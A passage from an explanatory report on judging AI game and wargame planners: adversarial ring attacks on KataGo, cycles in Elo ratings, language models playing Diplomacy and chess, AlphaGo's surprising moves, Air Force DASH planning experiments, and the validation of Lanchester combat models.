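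KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the ring trick was under way. This stopped the original attacker. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website accompanying the research, a retrained version from May 2023 beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games without search. But Wang and colleagues found that retrained attackers could win again, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) confirmed this on later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The table shows how newly trained ring attackers did against successive versions of KataGo. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the later study.

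| KataGo version | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before retraining | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

In the table, more search helped KataGo, but no version was immune to attack. The attackers differ from row to row, so we can't tell from the table whether KataGo was getting safer.

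Tseng and colleagues tried two stronger defences. First, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the defended program, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, so the defence had made attacks more difficult. Second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. A retrained attacker won 78 percent of games against this program at 65,536 visits, which rules out the original network design as the cause of the weakness. The researchers suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only copies of itself and may never face a strategy that those copies would not try.

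Most of these attacks exploit variations of one weakness. KataGo's developer made this point in the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, noting that the attacks on the nine-round defence and on the transformer both still targeted rings of stones. An exception is the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. That attacker won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack takes little computation, and think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as the defence in the nine-round experiment. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a possible way to reduce that computation,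 by searching directly for situations in which a program plays badly instead of training an opponent to find them.

KataGo's record is still a fair measure of how it does against ordinary opponents, so whether the weakness matters to a user depends on who the opponent will be. The attackers needed a copy of KataGo to practise on. An enemy who meets a military planner once, with no copy of it and no record of its games, could hardly do the same. But the Go expert needed only the records of the attacker's games to learn the ring trick. The trick was learned on KataGo, but it also worked against several other leading Go programs when humans used it.

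### Cycles and the choice of opponents

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. As in rock-paper-scissors, no player is best. Wang and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argued that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players improve. The cycle involving KataGo is a clear exception, although KataGo is the only one of the three players that is good at Go in the usual sense.

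Elo ratings can't represent a cycle. They rank all players on a single scale, so if A is rated above B and B above C, the formula must make A the favourite against C. Suppose A beats B in 90 percent of games, B beats C in 90 percent, and C beats A in 90 percent. If each plays the others equally often, all three win half their games and end up with the same rating. The formula then predicts an even contest for every pair, even though one player in each pair wins 90 percent of the time.

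The choice of opponents can also decide the ranking. Suppose a tester adds nine slightly altered copies of B to this group. Program A now plays ten versions of B and one C, and its average win rate rises from 50 to 83 percent. Program C plays the same ten versions of B and one A, and its average falls to 17 percent, although neither program has changed how it plays. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because research groups often build on one another's methods and enter similar programs.

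A report of results is therefore more useful if it gives the score for each pairing as well as the average. The opponents should also include some that play in different styles and at least one trained to beat the planner. The planner's worst score still depends on how hard the tester looked for opponents that could beat it, as the failed poker attack shows, but adding copies of a weak opponent can't raise that score.

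### Games with an answer key

For a few games, testers can evaluate a planner without an opponent. Chess has endgame tables that cover every position with seven or fewer pieces. Programmers built them by working backwards from final positions, such as checkmates, to record whether each position is a win, draw or loss if both sides play perfectly. A planner that moves from a won position to a drawn one has made a mistake, even if its opponent then blunders and loses. Testers can check every move in these positions against the tables, whereas a game played to the end gives them only one result for all of a player's decisions. Goodman and colleagues estimate that a player makes around 100,000 decisions in one game of Command, the wargame whose professional edition the Marine Corps tournament will use.

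But an endgame table assumes a perfect opponent. It rates two moves equally if both keep a draw, even though few humans may be able to find the right reply to one of them. The tables also don't cover the opening or middle of the game, when there are too many pieces on the board.

Two-player limit hold'em, a smaller version of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 10^14 decision points. A program named Cepheus essentially solved it in 2015, using more than 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage, as Lisý and Bowling report. Researchers can also calculate exactly how exploitable other programs for this version are. The no-limit version has more than 10^160 decision points, so Lisý and Bowling could establish only a lower bound on the programs' exploitability.

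No such key exists for a full wargame, but a tester can build scenarios small enough to solve, like the convoy game, and count how often the planner finds the best plan. Missing it would clearly be the planner's error, and finding it would be encouraging, though a planner that handles small cases may not handle large ones. KataGo's developer, for example, suspected that it had learned a way of judging groups of stones that worked locally but failed on larger groups.

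### Language models at the board

Most of the programs above were built for one game and trained on very large numbers of hands or positions. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly tested general-purpose language models, which have no special training for the game and receive the position as text. Their scores also depend on the harness, the software that describes the position to the model, asks for a move and passes the reply to the game.

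In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness that lets language models play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate, form alliances and then reveal their orders simultaneously. They used the "full-press" version, in which players can message one another. Earlier researchers had needed either the most capable models or extra training because a Diplomacy position contains so much information. Duffy and colleagues used data from test games to repeatedly revise the text description of the board, until a model with 24 billion parameters, small by current standards, could reliably complete a match without extra training. Larger models did best, but the smaller ones played adequately.

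Changing only how the harness describes the board can decide whether a model can play at all. When a model does badly under one harness, the cause may be its strategy or the way the software presented the board. Testers can partly separate these causes by running the same model under several harnesses. A ranking made with a single harness shows only which model plans best from that harness's description.

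Results in Diplomacy are also difficult to measure. Duffy and colleagues name the high variance of its matches as one reason so few people had studied it. If every game had one winner, seven equal players would each win about 14 percent of games. A model that won 20 percent would need to play about 145 games to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and each game requires many calls to seven models. The opponents matter even more than in Go, because they can form an alliance against the leader. A model may win because its opponents were easy to persuade, and do much worse against suspicious ones.

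Chess tests have also had small samples. In August 2025 the data-science platform Kaggle opened its Game Arena with a knockout chess tournament for eight language models. OpenAI's o3 won the final against xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none. If the two were equally strong and games couldn't be drawn, one of them would still win all four games one time in eight. The models also had to produce legal moves from a text description, and could forfeit by repeatedly failing. The results therefore measured how well a model kept track of the pieces as well as how well it planned.

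### Humans against an AI planner

The Marine Corps tournament uses a different kind of AI player, a Strategy Robot program that relies on game theory. Harper mentions a language model only as a tool for reviewing finished games. Sandholm, who co-wrote the 2026 paper on AIVAT, lists Strategy Robot among his affiliations, which links the tournament's opponent directly to the poker research described above. Play does not start until December, so there are no results yet.

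The AI's strength will be hard to judge from the scoreboard because only each player's best five scores in a scenario will count. If games could only be won or lost, about 3 percent of players equal to the AI would win their first five by luck. If a player's scores follow a normal distribution, the best five out of twenty will average about 1.2 standard deviations above that player's true average. To compare the humans with the AI, the organisers would need to publish every game.

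The human opponents aren't a random sample either. MeriTalk reports that the university will choose participants partly for their wargaming experience and will prefer people who have used the Command software. This should make the AI's opponents stronger than average and the test more demanding. It also means some of them will know the software's quirks better than they know naval combat.

Repeated play is better than a single match for finding tricks that beat the AI, because players meet the same AI many times and lose nothing by experimenting. If one player finds a trick that others can copy, the tournament will have revealed a problem that an average score would hide. The organisers would then have to work out whether the trick exploits a weakness in the AI or a fault in how the software models combat.

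## How to judge an unexpected move

An unexpected move by an AI planner may be an insight or a blunder, and the experts watching often can't tell which. The best-known examples come from March 2016, when the program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, describes it as a search combined with two neural networks, a policy network that selects moves and a value network that predicts the winner. AlphaGo learned first from thousands of games between human experts and then by playing against itself.

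### Moves 37 and 78

At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Go teachers had long advised against playing this far from the edge, because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory underneath. The move confused the commentators at first. Bailey (2017) recalls in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that Lee thought for 15 minutes before replying. According to Google, AlphaGo's data put the chance of a human playing there at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game.

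In game four, Lee played the unexpected move. AlphaGo held a strong position until his move 78, a wedge in the middle of the board, and Google again gives the chance of that move as 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Demis Hassabis, who led the AlphaGo team, wrote on Twitter that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chances was about 70 percent at move 79 and "dived on move 87", according to WFDD's *After three losses master go player scores win against computer*. By then AlphaGo had played three more moves based on a wrong estimate. It resigned after 180 moves, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016).

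The 1-in-10,000 figure measures how rarely a person would choose a move, not how good the move is. It was the same for a move that helped AlphaGo win one game and a move that helped beat it in another. The 70 percent figure does measure the quality of AlphaGo's position, but it was AlphaGo's own estimate, and AlphaGo's judgement was in doubt.

### What a surprise is evidence of

How far to trust a surprising move depends largely on how good the planner usually is. Suppose a strong planner and a weak planner each make 20 surprising moves in every 1,000. If 18 of the strong planner's surprising moves are good and the other 2 are blunders, a surprising move from it is good 90 percent of the time. If only 2 of the weak planner's are good, the figure is 10 percent.

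Suppose a tester has a check that passes 95 percent of good moves and 20 percent of blunders. The table shows the results of applying this check to each planner's 20 surprising moves.

| | Strong planner | Weak planner |
|---|---|---|
| Good moves that pass | 17.1 | 1.9 |
| Blunders that pass | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Share of passing moves that are good | 98% | 35% |
| Good moves that fail | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Blunders that fail | 1.6 | 14.4 |
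| Share of failing moves that are good | 36% | under 1% |

Even if a surprising move by the weak planner passes the same check, it is still more likely than not to be a blunder. For the strong planner, more than a third of the surprising moves that fail the check are good, so a commander who rejected all of them would discard some of the planner's best ideas.

The calculation is simpler with odds. Passing the check multiplies the odds that a move is good by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. For the weak planner's move, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 0.53 to 1, a probability of about 35 percent. If the move then passes a second check of the same quality, and the two checks make their mistakes independently, the probability rises to about 71 percent. Passing a third such check would raise it to 92 percent. But if the second check misses exactly the same blunders as the first, the probability stays at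 about 35 percent.

Testers can estimate the starting figures from positions with known answers. In chess endgames, for instance, they could collect the moves that surprised strong players and count how many preserved the win. The count depends on who is surprised, since many moves that a grandmaster would expect will surprise a beginner. It also depends on how the tester chose the examples. People still talk about move 37 partly because AlphaGo won the game, so a collection of famous surprises will contain too few blunders.

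A planner's record in a wargame shows only how often its unexpected moves scored well in the simulator, so it is weak evidence for an unexpected plan that depends on something the simulator models poorly.

### Searching for longer

The easiest way to check an unexpected move is to give the planner more time. A longer search can reveal an opponent's reply that the planner overlooked. If the planner's preferred move changes as the search continues, the original choice was probably unreliable.

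However, more time doesn't go equally to every move. Programs like AlphaGo repeatedly look at whichever move has the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average value the search has found for the move so far, and the other is a bonus for exploring it:

bonus = c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where P is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant. Suppose the search has tried neither of two moves, one with a P of 1 in 10 and the other with a P of 1 in 10,000. The second move needs a million times as many visits to the position to earn the same bonus, because the bonus grows only with the square root of N.

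In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a Go player who posts as Uberdude inferred that AlphaGo had examined move 78 very little before Lee played it, and so had little earlier analysis to reuse. A tester can partly get around this problem by forcing the search to examine particular moves, which works well when somebody already suspects which reply the planner has missed.

A longer search also keeps using the same value network. If that network misjudges a type of position, the search may only find more routes to positions of that type. KataGo's losses at ten million visits per move show that such an error can persist even in a very long search. More searching can't correct errors in the simulator or its data either.

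### Asking another program

A separate program with its own networks may not have the same blind spots. AI Sensei, a service for analysing Go games, later ran KataGo on both famous games. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have exchanged one other pair of moves first and then played AlphaGo's move 37. This is better evidence for the move than AlphaGo's win, since Lee could have lost for other reasons.

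In game four, by contrast, KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after Lee's wedge at move 78, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020). A forum user, apetresc, asked on the day of the game whether the wedge worked against the best reply, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016). If KataGo's analysis is right, it didn't, and Lee won because AlphaGo answered badly.

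Move 78 isn't a mistake just because it wouldn't beat KataGo. In a position that is lost against perfect play, every move loses, so perfect play can't be used to rank them. Lee's best chance was to find the move that AlphaGo was most likely to answer wrongly. The commentator Michael Redmond called move 78 brilliant, and that judgment can be right for a game against the AlphaGo of 2016.

A second opinion is more useful the more independent it is. KataGo and AlphaGo have similar designs, and the ring trick worked against several leading Go programs, so such programs may sometimes agree only because they share a weakness.

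Two wargame planners can have completely different designs and still be affected by the same faults in a simulator they both use. To check the simulator independently, a tester has to change the simulator as well as the planner.

### Playing out both moves

Another check is to return to the position before the surprising move and play two sets of games, one starting with that move and the other with the move experts expected. If the surprising move wins more often, that is evidence that it was better, and the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the position.

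The number of games needed can be large. Suppose one move wins 55 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. With n games for each move, the difference between the two win rates has a standard deviation of about 0.71/√n due to luck. A tester needs about 770 games for each move before a difference of 5 percentage points reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a computer combat model, the tester can often use fewer games by using the same random numbers for both moves. If a particular radar fails in the third hour of one game, it also fails in the third hour of the matching game, so the effect of that failure largely cancels out of the comparison.

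The comparison depends on who plays the remaining moves. If AlphaGo plays both sides, the opponent has the same weaknesses and may miss the reply that refutes the move. If people who don't understand the surprising move take over after it, they may follow it up badly and make a good idea look poor. The same problem arises when one staff writes a military plan and another carries it out. A tester can reduce the problem by using several kinds of player on each side, including an opponent trained specifically to defeat the surprising move.

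When the sides choose in secret, as in the convoy game, the result also holds only against the opponent in the trial. It can't show whether the move belonged in a good mixed strategy.

### Consistency tests

An evaluator can spot some errors even when nobody knows the right answer, because two of a planner's answers can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. In chess, for example, an engine should give a position and its left-right mirror image the same evaluation once neither side can castle. The researchers found a strong chess engine giving opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. They also tested forecasts and found that the language model GPT-4 predicted sports records that would get better and then worse, which a record can't do.

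AlphaGo's estimates in game four fail a test of this kind. Go has no dice or hidden cards, so a correct estimate can't fall if the program then plays the best moves. A fall from about 70 percent means that either the earlier estimate was too high or AlphaGo made a mistake afterwards. But this test revealed the problem only after AlphaGo had played the bad move. To get a warning beforehand, a tester has to compare the program's answers about positions the game hasn't reached yet.

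A tester can change a wargame scenario in many ways and compare the results. If the tester swaps the names of two identical ships, only the names in the plan should change. If Blue receives one more missile and nothing else changes, its estimated prospects in a straightforward battle shouldn't get worse. The tester has to choose these comparisons carefully, because a change can have side effects. Rotating a map of real terrain may put the sun in the pilots' eyes, and in a crisis an extra missile can make Blue worse off if it frightens Red into attacking first.

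A failed consistency test proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. Passing proves less, because a planner can make the same mistake both times. A program that gave every Go position a 50 percent chance of winning would pass the reflection test. In the earlier missile example, a planner that has never encountered jamming will rate the single salvo highly even if the ships are renamed or the map is rotated.

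### Teaching the idea to experts

If a surprising move comes from a sound general idea, people may be able to learn the idea and use it elsewhere. Schut and colleagues (2023) tested this with AlphaZero's chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They searched its neural network's activity for patterns that corresponded to chess ideas, and kept those that were uncommon in human play and that another program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

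The experiment is evidence that AlphaZero's unusual moves followed patterns, since a person can't learn a pattern from random blunders. It is weaker evidence that the ideas behind the moves were correct, because the researchers scored the grandmasters by whether they chose AlphaZero's move. A grandmaster who had learned one of AlphaZero's errors would also have scored higher. An idea can also be easy to teach but work only against a flawed opponent, as the ring trick does against KataGo.

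Go players did a less formal version of this check after AlphaGo's match. According to the American Go E-Journal (2016), DeepMind published commentaries that included AlphaGo's real-time assessments. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, report that players of all levels tried out new moves and strategies and often reconsidered inherited ideas. Their opponents were other people, who were trying to win and didn't share AlphaGo's networks. If an idea holds up through years of such games, that is stronger evidence for it than AlphaGo's own approval.

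Commanders can't do the same with an idea for attacking a carrier group. They can discuss it and practise parts of it in exercises, but really testing it would mean fighting a war they hope to avoid. Most of the available evidence on military plans therefore comes from expert judgment.

### Experts as judges of whole plans

An expert can object to a plan for reasons that the simulator leaves out, such as fog or a tired crew. The computer checks can't do this if they all use the same simulator. But experts also share training and doctrine, so an unfamiliar plan may look wrong to all of them for the same reason. If a panel of experts had rated AlphaGo's move 37 within seconds of seeing it, they might well have rejected it.

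The U.S. Air Force has used expert judgement in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. It held three in 2025, at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Software teams watched military crews work on planning problems, built tools to help them, and compared the results. Most of the published figures come from the Air Force's own public affairs office or interviews with its officers.

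The DASH-2 experiment, in the summer of 2025, was about choosing a weapon for each target. Six industry teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to build their tools. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than the human-only teams. Their accuracy was "on par" with humans'.

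Other accounts of the software's speed vary widely. Major General Robert Claude said that it produced 10 courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from these figures that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiments, said the machines were 16 times faster. The two officers may have been measuring different tasks, or different stages of the same task. The machines were faster in every account, but a planner who wants to know how much time a tool would save can't choose between 16 and 400 without knowing what each one measures.

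AI tools can also produce more plans than experts have time to review. According to Henley, two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An expert who spent one minute on each would need more than 100 hours to review one company's output. Reviewers would therefore have to judge a sample or rely on the tool's own ranking. The quality of the few plans that reach a commander matters more than the average quality of all 6,000.

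### The infrared weapon and the clouds

Claude said that some of the DASH-2 plans weren't completely viable, and the errors were subtle. In an example he gave The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*), the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud and bad weather, an error that a reviewer would miss without considering the forecast.

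This mistake could have had several causes. The planner was at fault if it received the forecast and the sensor's limits but didn't use them. If nobody gave it the forecast, the fault lay in the inputs, and if the sensor was wrongly listed as usable in cloud, the fault lay in the weapons data. The simulation may also have been unable to represent the effect of cloud on a sensor, in which case even a perfect planner that relied on the simulation would have had no reason to choose another weapon.

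Claude's comments to Breaking Defense suggest that the software caused the DASH-2 errors. He said that its builders have to include the right factors and that two weeks left no time for all the checks. However, weather was also missing from much of the simulation. Henley writes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that simulation limits prevented the organisers from fully integrating it in the DASH series. In DASH-3, people therefore added effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand, a practice called white carding. The published accounts don't establish whether the planner or its inputs caused the DASH-2 errors.

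The fix may be simple in either case. Henley reports that in one instance a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. This is encouraging for developers, who can remove a repeated error with one correction. It also means the validity rate depended heavily on one programmer's decision, and a tool with a 90 percent rate could do much worse on a new type of problem.

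### The 97 percent result

DASH-3 required more complete plans. American, Canadian and British operators worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Henley quotes Ohlund's figures for the results. The humans took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The machines took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 percent.

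Henley gives neither the number of plans behind these percentages nor the criteria for calling a plan valid. If the percentages are simple shares of plans, rounded to the nearest whole percent, the 97 percent figure requires at least 29 plans (28 valid out of 29), and the 48 percent figure requires at least 21. Even with samples this small, luck would be unlikely to explain the whole gap, provided that each plan was a separate test. The evidence would be much weaker if the plans were, for example, 29 variations on one airstrike.

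The 97 percent is also the best score in a group of tools, while the 48 percent describes the humans as a whole. Suppose seven tools each produce valid plans 90 percent of the time, and experts judge 29 plans from each. The highest of the seven scores will average about 97 percent by luck alone. A fairer comparison would use the tools' average score, or the best tool's score on new problems. The best tool might still be far ahead of the humans, but its true rate could easily be below 97 percent.

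The conditions of the test matter more than either of these points. Ohlund described several in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems that went beyond air operations, put them under time pressure, and replaced the real weapons data they knew with unclassified approximations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare capabilities. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and the humans often forgot or misremembered the details.

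The team behind the 97 percent tool had also prepared the briefing for its software by normalising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form the software could use. The score therefore reflects both the software and this preparation. Human operators might also have done better with tidier spreadsheets, or with a simple program that looked up each missile's range. DASH-3 is good evidence that software can apply a new set of documents faster and more accurately than people under pressure, but much weaker evidence that it plans better than an experienced staff using familiar systems.

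A valid plan isn't necessarily a good one, either. In the convoy game, going north and going south are both valid, but one may be much better than the other. Ohlund said the machines considered risk, fuel, time limits, routes and the mix of forces, which mostly determine whether a plan is workable. A tool that produces cautious plans could satisfy all these conditions without finding the best option, while one with a lower validity rate might occasionally find something excellent. The human participants seem to have used the tools with this in mind. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

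The accounts also disagree about whether weather was a focus of DASH-3. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the unit that hosted the experiment, called weather data a key focus, but Ohlund told Henley that it was not a primary focus. Weather had caused one of the few errors described from DASH-2, so it would help to know whether the DASH-3 raters marked plans down for ignoring it.

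Organisers could answer most of these questions with little effort. They could put human and machine plans into the same format, hide their origin, and have several experts separately rate whether each plan would work and how good it is. They could also include some plans with known faults, such as using an infrared weapon under thick cloud, to find out how many the raters miss. This would provide the pass rates needed for the calculation for surprising moves.

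### Experiments in 2026

The Air Force continued the series in 2026 with harder problems, but has published less about the quality of the plans. In May it held a larger experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, which linked tools for three steps in sequence: identifying possible actions, matching weapons or other capabilities to them, and building full courses of action. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes the operators as "expert evaluators" who looked for limits in the software's reasoning and reported them to the developers sitting behind them. The lead researcher said that the number and quality of the plans rose remarkably in the second week.

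One captain said that his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken the week before. Some of this improvement may have come from the same people becoming more familiar with the problems over the week. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the data was still being analyzed and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Neither account gives a validity rate.

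A Space Force officer led the crew in the next DASH experiment, in July 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software measured the crews' work in real time, both with and without the companies' tools. This comparison could separate the effect of a tool from the effect of the problem, but Henley gives no figures for speed or validity. Ohlund said the experiment focused on game theory and ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. A rating of valid or invalid is less informative for such problems, because experts can agree that two plans are workable and still disagree about which to choose.

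Wargames still leave out some of that ambiguity. On November 30, 2026, Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate", even for Blue's own forces. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports his suggestion that AI personas of commanders and operators might help. Until wargames can represent the fog of war, a plan that experts approve in one may depend on Blue knowing things a real commander would have to guess.

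## Errors in the simulator and its data

The Air Force knows that its wargames leave out the fog of war, but a simulator can also contain faults that nobody has noticed. Military organisations have three procedures for dealing with such faults. *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models* (Vinyard, 2001) defines verification as checking that programmers coded the model properly, validation as checking that the model is appropriate for a particular real-world purpose, and accreditation as a decision maker's official approval to use it.

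In the earlier missile example, suppose the program subtracts the 24 intercepted missiles twice. Verification should catch this, because the program doesn't do what its designers specified. It wouldn't catch the missing jammers, because the designers never specified any, so only validation could reveal them. *The Expected Results Method for Data Verification* (Monday, 2015) treats the accuracy of the software, the accuracy of the data and the capability of the model as separate conditions for a credible simulation. Accreditation settles who takes responsibility for using the model, rather than detecting errors.

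In *The Base of Sand Problem*, a RAND paper on American combat models, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) argued that the office sponsoring a study should judge whether a model suits that study, because validation is always for a particular purpose. They disliked the word "validation" because it suggests more certainty than anyone has about war, and they complained that people confused it with approval.

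### Looking right, matching the past and predicting

The easiest way to validate a simulator is face validation, which means showing experts its results and asking whether they look right. This catches obvious errors, such as tanks driving across a lake. But Davis and Blumenthal reported that military organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster, or because it agreed with the impressions of the most senior relevant officer. A simulator chosen this way will seldom produce results its experts don't expect, so it is a poor tool for judging a plan that surprises them.

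A harder test is to give the simulator the forces from a past battle and compare the results with history. A match proves less if the tester set some of the inputs after seeing the outcome. *Validating A Combat Model (Part IV)* (Lawrence, 1997) describes a test of a model named the TNDM on battles from the First World War onwards. Lawrence's team first ran each battle assuming that both sides' troops were equally effective. From the result they worked out how much more effective one side must have been, then ran the battle again with that figure. The first run is a fair test of whether the model can pick the winner. The rerun should come closer to history even if the model is poor, because the effectiveness figure came from the battle's own result.

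To test whether a model can predict outcomes, a tester has to estimate such figures from some battles and apply them to others. Even then, as Champagne and Hill point out in *Simulation validation with historic outcomes*, a battle usually happens only once. A simulator with random elements might produce a thousand different endings, and there is only one real ending to compare them with. If the simulator puts Blue's losses anywhere between 100 and 10,000, a real loss of 2,000 fits that range, but almost any other figure would too.

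### Lanchester's square law

Many combat models calculate losses with equations that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. In the best-known version, every unit can aim at any enemy unit, so a side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. Let B and R be the numbers of Blue and Red units still fighting, and let β and ρ be the rates at which one Blue unit and one Red unit destroy enemies. Then

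dB/dt = −ρR and dR/dt = −βB.

The quantity βB² − ρR² stays constant throughout the battle, because its rate of change, 2βB × (−ρR) − 2ρR × (−βB), is zero. If it is positive, Red runs out of units first and loses, and if it is negative, Blue does. The law is named for the squares, which mean that doubling the size of a force helps as much as making each of its units four times as effective.

Suppose 1,000 Blue units attack 800 Red units, and each Red unit is 1.5 times as effective as a Blue one. With β = 1 and ρ = 1.5, the quantity βB² − ρR² is 1,000² − 1.5 × 800² = 40,000. When Red has no units left, B² = 40,000, so Blue wins with 200 units left. If each Red unit is instead 1.6 times as effective, the quantity is −24,000, and Red wins with √(24,000/1.6) units left, or about 122.

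The two sides are evenly matched at an effectiveness ratio of 1.5625, only about 4 percent above 1.5. Few analysts would claim to know the effectiveness of an enemy's troops that precisely. If the database lists 1.5 but the true ratio is 1.6, the simulator will recommend an attack in which Blue loses its whole force. A planner that follows this recommendation has made no error of its own.

The choice of equation can matter as much as the data. Lanchester's linear law is for unaimed fire, such as shelling a wood, where losses also depend on how many targets the wood contains. Each side loses units at a rate proportional to B × R, the product of the two sides' unit counts, and βB − ρR stays constant, where β and ρ are the effectiveness of Blue's and Red's units. Suppose Blue has 1,000 units and Red has 800, each 1.6 times as effective as one of Blue's. Under the square law, Blue loses all its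 units if it fights Red's whole force at once. If Blue can catch Red in two groups of 400 and fight one group at a time, it wins with about 699 units left, the square root of 1,000² − 1.6 × 400² − 1.6 × 400² = 488,000. Under the linear law, Red wins with 175 units left whether Blue divides it or not.

### Tests at Kursk and the Ardennes

For most older battles, historians know only each side's troop numbers at the start and end, and either law can fit those figures. Daily records from two Second World War battles, Kursk in 1943 and the Ardennes in 1944–45, made stricter tests possible. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) explains that designers built both databases to validate combat models.

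*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reviews analysts' findings. In 1995 Bracken fitted an equation with five adjustable numbers to ten days of data from the Ardennes campaign and interpreted the result as support for the linear law. Ten days give only twenty loss figures, one for each side per day, so such a flexible equation could fit them fairly well by chance. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. He favoured a logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers, not the enemy's.

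Two later studies compared all three laws: *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations to the Battle of Kursk* (Lucas and Dinges, 2004) and *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004). The table gives their R² values as Pincombe and colleagues report them. R² is the share of the variation in losses that the equation accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time.

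| Study and data | Linear | Logarithmic | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Dinges, Kursk, only troops in action that day | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Lucas and Turkes, Kursk | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Lucas and Turkes, Ardennes, soldiers and weapons | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Lucas and Turkes, Ardennes, soldiers only | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

Lucas and Dinges also divided Kursk into four phases, according to whether the Germans were attacking prepared defences, attacking hasty ones, resisting a counterattack or withdrawing. All three laws then reached an R² of about 0.8. But a model that ignored force sizes and used only the average losses for each phase did equally well. The improvement seems to have come from knowing what the armies were doing, and the equations added little.

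Ammunition records suggest one reason for the poor fits. Lanchester's equations assume that more soldiers do more shooting, but Pincombe and colleagues found that from the fourth day at Kursk, the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans used each day had no relation to how many Germans were fighting. This weight multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers correlated closely with Soviet losses, at 0.89.

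These results don't rule out the square law for a short fight between two groups of tanks. In *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rules in Ground Combat*, Davis (1995) assumed that the law held in small areas and found that whether any such law held for the larger battle depended on how quickly each side could learn what was happening, decide and move its forces. The evidence from Kursk and the Ardennes mainly counts against simulators that apply one fixed equation to whole armies.

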